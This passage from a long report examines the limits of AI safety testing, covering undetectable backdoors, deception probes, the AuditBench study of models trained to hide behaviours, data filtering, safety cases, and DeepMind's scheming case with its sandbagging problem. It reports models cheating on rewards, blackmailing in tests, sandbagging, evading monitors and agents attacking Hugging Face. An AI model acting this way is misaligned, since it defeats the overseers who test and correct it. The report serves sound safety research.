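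(ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, roughly 10,000 times smaller than before. To stop a tester from using earlier queries to find the trigger, Srivastava scatters the triggering inputs at random, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting one. But then users hit a triggering input as rarely as testers do, so missing it makes little difference to the estimate.

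He turns to cryptography to recover the large gap. A *trapdoor one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Suppose a model receives two strings and misbehaves only if applying such a function to the second gives the first. Whoever holds the key can trigger the model every time, while a tester can only guess. This result depends on the unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also requires that the tester can't compute the function, or they could pick any second string and work out the first. The theorem describes sabotage better than accidents, because someone with the key has to supply the triggers.

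*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a *backdoor*, or hidden trigger, that no efficient tester can detect from the model's behaviour. For some kinds of model, the tester can't detect it even from the weights and training data. Cryptography matters more when the tester can look inside the model. Against a black-box tester, who can only query the model, a saboteur could use a long random password as the trigger, provided that the people using the model knew it and the testers didn't.

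Srivastava's preprint is rough in places, and one of its later proofs still contains an abandoned calculation. But the bound for passive testers follows from a standard statistical argument and doesn't depend on that proof.

### Rice's theorem and finite machines

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about analysing a program rather than sampling its behaviour. Under the theorem, no method can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

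Let φ_*p* be the function that program *p* computes. Let *C* be a set of programs whose membership depends only on behaviour, so that if φ_*p* = φ_*q*, then *p* and *q* are either both in *C* or both outside it. An algorithm can decide which programs belong to *C* only if *C* is empty or contains every program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Similarly, for any program, one can write a second program that performs a forbidden action if the first ever stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm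 can solve in general.

For a simple prohibition, Pérez-Acle distinguishes catching violations from confirming compliance. Someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no method can eventually confirm every program that complies. This is the same difference as between finding one success and checking every possible use, and it remains even for someone who can read the code. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm all the programs that obey it, or even all those that break it.

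The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, and it rules out only a method that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Developers don't need a method that does all of this. They can prove that one particular program is safe, as engineers might do for the short program that blocks large payments. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it can't show to be safe, though it will also reject some safe programs.

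A real computer has finite memory, and a program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for 2^*m* steps without a violation or any new input, it has returned to an earlier state and will keep repeating the same steps without a violation. Safety is therefore decidable in principle, so Rice's theorem has little direct bearing on a finite system. But running a program for that many steps is infeasible even when its memory is tiny. With 300 bits, which hold fewer than 40 characters of text, it can have about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

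A cleverer checker can't always avoid this much computation. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the program has a time limit of *T* steps, any prediction the checker makes well before the limit will be wrong. An always-correct checker therefore needs on the order of *T* steps for some programs, about as long as running them. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for AI agents with limits on memory, values and running time. Deciding whether such agents are safe is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution.

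*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) tries to extend undecidability to finite systems. It disputes an argument by Melo and colleagues that Rice's theorem need not apply to finite systems that always halt. The paper relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list every statement that is true in all finite structures. But that theorem doesn't rule out certifying a single finite system, which is what a developer wants to do.

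In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any finite set of guardrails will miss some harmful prompts. But the unprovable statement in the proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful.

### Worst cases and trained models

These are worst-case results. They show that for every tester of a certain kind, there is some model that would fool it. They don't show that Astra, or any other model a developer has trained, is such a model. Srivastava says that his bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat a checker, and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not trained models, so the simulations don't show how often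 training produces a model that would fool its tester.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which a few tests are enough. A *parity function* computes whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd. Suppose a tester knows that a model computes some parity function on 100-bit strings but not whether it is the right one. Any wrong parity function differs from the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong model has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Those 20 tests support a conclusion about all 2^100 inputs because this kind of model can't be wrong on just a few of them.

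Trained models may have useful structure of their own. A model that has learned a general method for adding long numbers seems unlikely to fail on three particular sums and no others. Models' failures also show signs of regularity. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, and Jones and colleagues could often forecast a model's most dangerous responses from a much smaller sample of queries. However, Bloomfield and Rushby think language models have huge numbers of individually rare defects, which is closer to the case that Wu and colleagues prove hopeless.

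Training also limits which triggers a model can have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule's secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when recovering the rule would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

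This makes it less likely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident. But in Kaneko, the defender has access to the model's weights and to examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and someone testing for an unknown danger has no such examples. A secret phrase is easy to learn from examples but very hard to guess, because five words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 3 × 10^23 sequences. The password-locked models show that training can install a trigger of this kind, so the worst case is a realistic concern wherever someone has a motive to hide a behaviour and a chance to influence the training.

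For models that nobody has sabotaged, the dispute is about whether developers can know that the helpful structure is there. Franco and Gershenson argue that building a checker for a limited class of agents leaves the same problem "in a different coat", because someone still has to determine which agents belong to the class. The objection is strong for an inspector who receives arbitrary programs, but a developer is in a better position because it chose the model's architecture, data and training method and doesn't have to allow for every possible program.

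So far, though, that knowledge hasn't given developers a guarantee like the one for parity functions. A much weaker guarantee could still be useful. For instance, a developer might be able to establish that if a model fails on any request of a certain type, it fails on at least 1% of them. If the model then passed 299 tests drawn at random from that type, the developer could rule out every failure of that type with 95% confidence. Normally, passing those tests would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate was below 1%. But the tests can't establish the premise, because a model that fails on only three inputs would almost certainly pass them too. The developer would have to establish it from knowledge of how the model works or how training shaped it.

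## What can evidence from inside a model or from its training add?

Unlike a black-box tester, a developer can record every number its model computes, search its training data and check which behaviour training rewarded. This evidence might explain why a test found no dangerous ability, and so distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that is hiding it.

### Reading a model's activations

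As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *hᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

score = *w₁h₁* + *w₂h₂* + … + *b*

Researchers choose the weights so that examples of lying, say, score high and honest examples score low. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

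*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. Given one case of falsification and one harmless case, its falsification probe would score the falsification higher 97.9% of the time. The share of falsification it caught depended on the threshold for raising an alarm. When the probe flagged 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but when it flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If the probe raises no alarm, the odds of falsification therefore fall by a factor of at most 2.3 at the first threshold and 1.2 at the second. At a rate of 2% per turn, an honest run of 20 turns would have a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

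The agents in these records were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe therefore had no access to anything that Gemini computed but didn't write down.

How well a probe works also depends on the kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline by only 0.032, on a scale where perfect detection is 1. Picking the best probe for each type of deception raised the gain to 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that matched probes often help when testers know the type in advance, but testers who don't know it can't choose the right probe.

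### Why a probe needs known cases

If most of the lies in a probe's training examples are about money, the probe may learn to detect talk of money. Even a probe that finds the right concept shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the model acts on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, stresses that such findings need careful interpretation. It also says it isn't clear whether current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

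Testers therefore have to check a probe on cases where they know the truth. Suppose it flags a share *d* of deceptive runs and a share *f* of honest ones. If it flags a share *m* of all runs, the true rate of deception is

(*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

Small errors in the validation can completely change the conclusion. With *d* = 60%, *f* = 2% and *m* = 3%, the true rate is 1.7%. If *f* were really 1%, the true rate would double to 3.4%, and if *f* were 3%, it would be zero.

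Nobody has a collection of confirmed cases in which a frontier model hid its own long-term goals, so researchers test their tools on problems they planted themselves. The experiment with the "§" sign was one such test.

### AuditBench's 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest such check so far. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from demonstrations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods produced 56 models.

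An investigating agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text.

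Internal tools helped less, and only on some models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Examples only | Almost none |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Confessions penalised | Success fell by 3.8 points |

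Some tools that surfaced good evidence in isolation did little to help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three reasons. First, the agent often didn't use its tools. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools misled the agent. For example, steering the models towards honesty led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Third, the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about code.

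Internal tools did sometimes help. In one of the models that were biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that needed no internal access.

A stronger investigator might use the tools better. But ten guesses is generous, and narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are easier to find than those of natural misalignment. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

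An advantage of internal evidence is that it doesn't depend on what a model writes. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint. We would also need to know how often those signs appear when nothing is wrong. It also reports that Anthropic ran about 12 assessments in parallel for 24 hours before staff could use the model as an agent. The team included interpretability researchers, but the summary says these assessments did not catch the model's most concerning behaviours.

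### Knowledge the model never had

When a model shows no sign of an ability in testing, a developer that kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data has a reason to believe the model really lacks that ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about the missing subject, and their scores on unrelated tests didn't drop.

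The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of such further training, but the filtering held for 10,000. In the password-locked models, by contrast, a single good example often restored a hidden skill. Resistance to further training is therefore evidence that an ability is absent rather than hidden.

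The unfiltered model was a weak positive control. It showed that the questions could detect the knowledge, but the researchers trained it only until it scored about 50% on a four-option test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used selected questions that were harder to guess.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which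 is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger.

A developer with such evidence could make a claim that tests alone can't support:

*The model never learned the facts in this body of documents, and nobody could teach it them for less than budget B.*

The first half concerns a finite collection of text, which the developer can search, rather than an endless set of possible prompts. It also holds in every scaffold that doesn't supply the missing facts. The second half depends partly on what data an attacker can get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test and training material they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they think an attacker might struggle to obtain good examples of truly dangerous knowledge. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of training is not much in absolute terms.

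The claim has several weaknesses:

- **Facts from elsewhere.** When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A web search could do the same, although people can search the web without a model too. No defence in the study survived a combination of further training and supplied passages.
- **Traces in other text.** Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes the filters.
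- **General skills and propensities.** A developer can't remove the knowledge behind hacking without also removing much of what makes a model good at programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity.

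### What training rewarded

For propensities, the more relevant evidence is a record of what the model was rewarded for. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training environments for ways to earn rewards by cheating, and fixed numerous problems. It also looked for environments that might reward the pursuit of power or resources, and found none that scored highly. Anthropic hasn't measured how well the check for cheating works, and knows that this check missed some faulty environments.

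Anthropic says that training records could reveal some problems but not others. If training rewards cheating, the records should show signs of it, whether the model learns only to cheat or also misbehaves in other ways. But a model can also learn bad behaviour from the text it is trained on before any rewards are given, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. Training examples that are harmless individually can teach bad behaviour in combination. The records would show no sign of a problem in these cases, or if a model deliberately behaved well throughout training.

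Developers can also compare a new model with older or smaller ones. Anthropic argued that its earlier models showed no signs of dangerous goals in use, and that Mythos Preview came from a similar process. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Small changes to Anthropic's usual training did not readily produce subtle misalignment in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 models, but those models are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

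### What researchers can prove about a network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a network labels an image *x₀* as a cat. Researchers might try to prove that

for every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x₀* by more than ε, the label is still "cat".

Many tools do this by calculating ranges. If two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must give a result between −1 and 2. The tool carries such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, the proof is complete. If the ranges overlap, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

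Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems on which researchers compare these tools. Some examples:

| Network's task | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
| Planning power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
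| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | The vehicle appears at about the requested distance |

Research groups, including some that build the tools, proposed these problems. A tool may run out of time before solving one. The networks in the first row are transformers, the type behind modern language models, but their designers deliberately made them small and shallow. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as the Llama model in AuditBench.

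Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the running system. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the organisers had to revise their rules for cases where rounding could change the answer.

The tools will improve. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second among 13 entrants. But better tools won't solve the problem of stating what to prove. "No pixel value changes by more than 1/255" is a precise condition, but whether an answer "does not help cause severe harm" depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. The same explanation of a virus can help a doctor or a terrorist, and several harmless answers can add up to a dangerous plan. O'Brien and colleagues observe that attempts to draw the boundary usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

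In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The proof would depend on the world model, so an error in that model could make the proof worthless. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world, and that many AI threats are too complex to model well enough.

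The objection is strongest for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects pass through millions of people. It is weaker for a system with a narrow job, such as balancing a power grid, because engineers already have good models of the equipment and can state its limits in numbers. Engineers might need a proof there only about a small checker, like the program that blocks large payments, rather than the whole network.

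### Which limits each kind of evidence eases

| Evidence | Limit on testing that it eases | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readings | A model may recognise a test without writing that it has | Nobody knows the miss rate for misalignment that arises naturally |
| Filtered training data | Poor elicitation or sandbagging can make an ability look absent | Users can supply missing facts, and general skills remain |
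| Records of rewards | Tests cover few of the situations in which a model might misbehave | Bad behaviour can arise without any reward for it |
| Formal proof | A few failures can hide among a vast number of inputs | The network must be small and the property precise |

Dangers that nobody has thought of are still hard to find with any of these methods. Researchers have to choose the concept a probe looks for, the subject a filter removes and the property a proof establishes. Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception, because researchers don't have to name the features in advance. But a person or an agent still has to notice which of many features matters, and AuditBench's investigator often failed to do so even when it was shown the relevant one.

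## Can test results support a strong safety claim about a highly capable system?

Test scores, probe readings and training records are evidence, and someone has to argue from them to the conclusion that a system is safe. A *safety case* is that argument in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the practice comes from safety-critical engineering. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 survey by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, reports that six British industries use it.

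In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, a developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the software and human reviewers around the model, and the setting in which the system will operate. It then replaces the vague promise of "no catastrophe" with a list of specific outcomes to avoid, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, it argues that no part of the system is likely to cause any of these outcomes, alone or by interacting with other parts. The developer can also assign a probability to each step and combine them. The survey gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during deployment as an example of an acceptable total.

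### Why won't the robber steal the diamond?

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

| Type of argument | Claim about the AI system | Claim about the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | He is an infant |
| Control | It can't cause one under the restrictions in place | He is in jail |
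| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | He doesn't steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it to be safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety |

They expect developers to move down this table as AI becomes more powerful.

An inability argument makes the most direct use of capability tests. In its standard form it has six premises:

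1. A red team has identified the ways in which users or the model could cause the harm.
2. It has designed safe substitute tasks, and a model that fails these can't carry out any of the harmful strategies.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after training on them.
4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will still be unable to do the tasks after any learning or modification during deployment.
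6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are.

Only the third premise is a test result. If each of the six premises has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. In those cases the test results no longer support the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true, so this isn't a 6% chance of catastrophe. To limit the chance of any false premise to one in a million, a developer would need to limit the chance for each premise to about one in six million. Nobody can be that sure that testers thought of every strategy that mattered.

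A control argument needs evidence that neither the model nor its users can get past the monitoring and restrictions around it.

A trustworthiness argument requires the model to behave well in a wide variety of tests and keep doing so after release. The survey lists jailbreaks that the testers didn't find and inputs too rare to appear in testing as two obstacles. A developer might overcome them by showing that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or by examining its internal workings to tell whether it "knows" that an action is harmful. Clymer and colleagues think either approach will probably require fundamental research advances.

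Deference arguments depend on trustworthiness arguments, since the developer has to establish that the AI adviser is honest before relying on its judgement.

### Did inability arguments fail within a year?

The survey's examples of substitute tasks are scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapons and setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Tasks like these go out of date quickly. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

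Those figures come from *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, which Transformer published in early 2025. In it, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR agreed that developers would need a different argument and said the field was "not at all" ready for the change.

The forecast was right about biology. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that by the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons. The companies were managing the risk with refusals, monitoring and bans. None had shown that a novice could succeed, but an inability argument fails as soon as the developer can't defend it.

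In December 2025, OpenAI said it was assuming that new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk and that it would rely on layers of safeguards. Proof of that risk came in September 2026, when Astra met the company's Critical threshold.

Shlegeris was too early about scheming and AI research. DeepMind published a new inability argument about scheming in May 2025, and in May 2026 METR still accepted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. Inability arguments also still apply to weaker models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in late 2025 without publishing any safety tests, and Transformer wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

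### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025 is worth following in full, because it states its premises more openly than most developers do. It concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, by a model that the company's own staff use. It runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*.
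2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. Therefore it couldn't cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness here means knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, being able to use them, and seeking out more.

The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, that at least one of these is missing, and that severe harm therefore can't happen. The logic is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise.

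DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing models to employees. It says that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

The second premise rests on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests that DeepMind gave the model. DeepMind compared the model's stealth scores with those of a small number of people. In one stealth test, the model had to spot an opportunity for subversion, remove the traces and avoid detection afterwards. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. In nine of the awareness tests, the model could finish a task only by noticing that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

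A six-person team led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months on an external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). For each claim, the team asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the idea behind the likelihood ratio, but the reviewers thought precise numbers would be too subjective and used grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

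| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Current models don't reliably show the aware behaviour that these tasks measure | Moderate |
| They lack the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The grades are lower for the broad claims than for the narrow ones because a model can fail the tests for reasons other than lacking the ability. It might miss the configuration file because it gives up easily or uses tools poorly. Most of the tests also covered only a model working alone in a single session. A deployed agent may have a memory, more tools and a prompt that describes the company's network, so it may not have to work out its situation for itself.

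Not every stealth test supported DeepMind's claim that the model lacked stealth. Models influenced people's decisions without being noticed in 35% to 56% of attempts. The reviewers found that only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support, and they counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct ones.

### The sandbagging circle

The reviewers' most serious objection is that DeepMind assumed what it was trying to prove. A model that understood its situation could recognise an awareness test and deliberately fail it. DeepMind can treat failure as a sign of inability only if it assumes that the model didn't fail on purpose, and the obvious reason to assume so is that the model lacks awareness.

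The argument has to allow for a model with a motive to deceive its testers, because DeepMind's conclusion is supposed to hold "even if it was misaligned".

DeepMind's conclusion requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it could still hold if the tests were wrong about the other. Sandbagging weakens this safeguard, because a sandbagging model would deliberately fail both sets of tests.

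DeepMind could avoid this circularity with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, training on good demonstrations restored hidden skills in the password-locked models, and evidence from a model's internals might help too. The reviewers found no measure against sandbagging in the case, though this doesn't suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging. Models of that generation may well have been too weak to do it consistently, but DeepMind would have to support that claim separately.

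### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the meaning of "severe"

The reviewers argue against the first premise by citing disasters that required no stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases somebody had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

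These accidents show that one harmful change can get through ordinary oversight even when no highly skilled person is hiding it. A misaligned model could make such a change and pass it off as a mistake. Because these were accidents, we can't use them to estimate how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed.

Whether incidents such as Knight Capital's loss and the CrowdStrike outage refute DeepMind's premise depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that description. DeepMind could keep its premise by setting a high enough threshold, but its safety case would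 then not cover multi-billion-dollar disasters.

DeepMind explained its top-level claim to the reviewers before they began and had the chance to comment on a draft. It had already conceded many of the objections in its own paper, including that the model might be sandbagging, that the human comparison was small and noisy, and that AI agents might act too fast for human oversight or write more code than people could check. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months.

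It's unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, and some of their complaints, such as the one about the missing formal hazard log, would be harsh if it was only research. They also said the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the assurance method they apply and recommend, but the objections about sandbagging and narrow tests don't depend on it.

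### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has submitted its own arguments to outside review several times. In a pilot report from summer 2025, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft, and later reviews have done the same.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

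Two months later, METR (2026) published a harsher review. It assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

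In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion partly on evidence that became available only after release. That evidence is useful for deciding whether to keep a model in service, but a developer can't use it to justify releasing the model. As models improve, a few weeks without incident become less reassuring, since the most worrying harms could take months to prepare.

The second review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate that work. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside the company, METR found that this speed-up had begun. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration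 to AI.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which no test of the model could have revealed.

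The report covers events up to 15 July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it mentions an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. By the time of METR's investigation, Anthropic had also trained a Model 3 and a Model 4.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, stressed METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands relative to the policy. He also accepted that Anthropic's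 heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, it described a risk assessment process for its released models. The process covered internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk of models evading oversight. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened its sandboxes and network access and began rewriting its safety rules. A September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, applied the idea of a safety case to training, during which a model can already do harm.

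### Can better testing provide the missing assurance?

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, think test results cannot support a strong safety claim about a highly capable system. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that no amount of extra effort will let tests of observed behaviour establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. They make an exception for misuse if testers can reliably outperform attackers, but they think current testing falls well short of this. For a model acting on its own, they know of no comparable standard, even in theory.

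Their argument shows that a test alone can't set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. A broader argument that includes test results still can, if the model falls far enough short of the dangerous capability, as GPT-2 does. The most capable models no longer have that margin in biology or cybersecurity.

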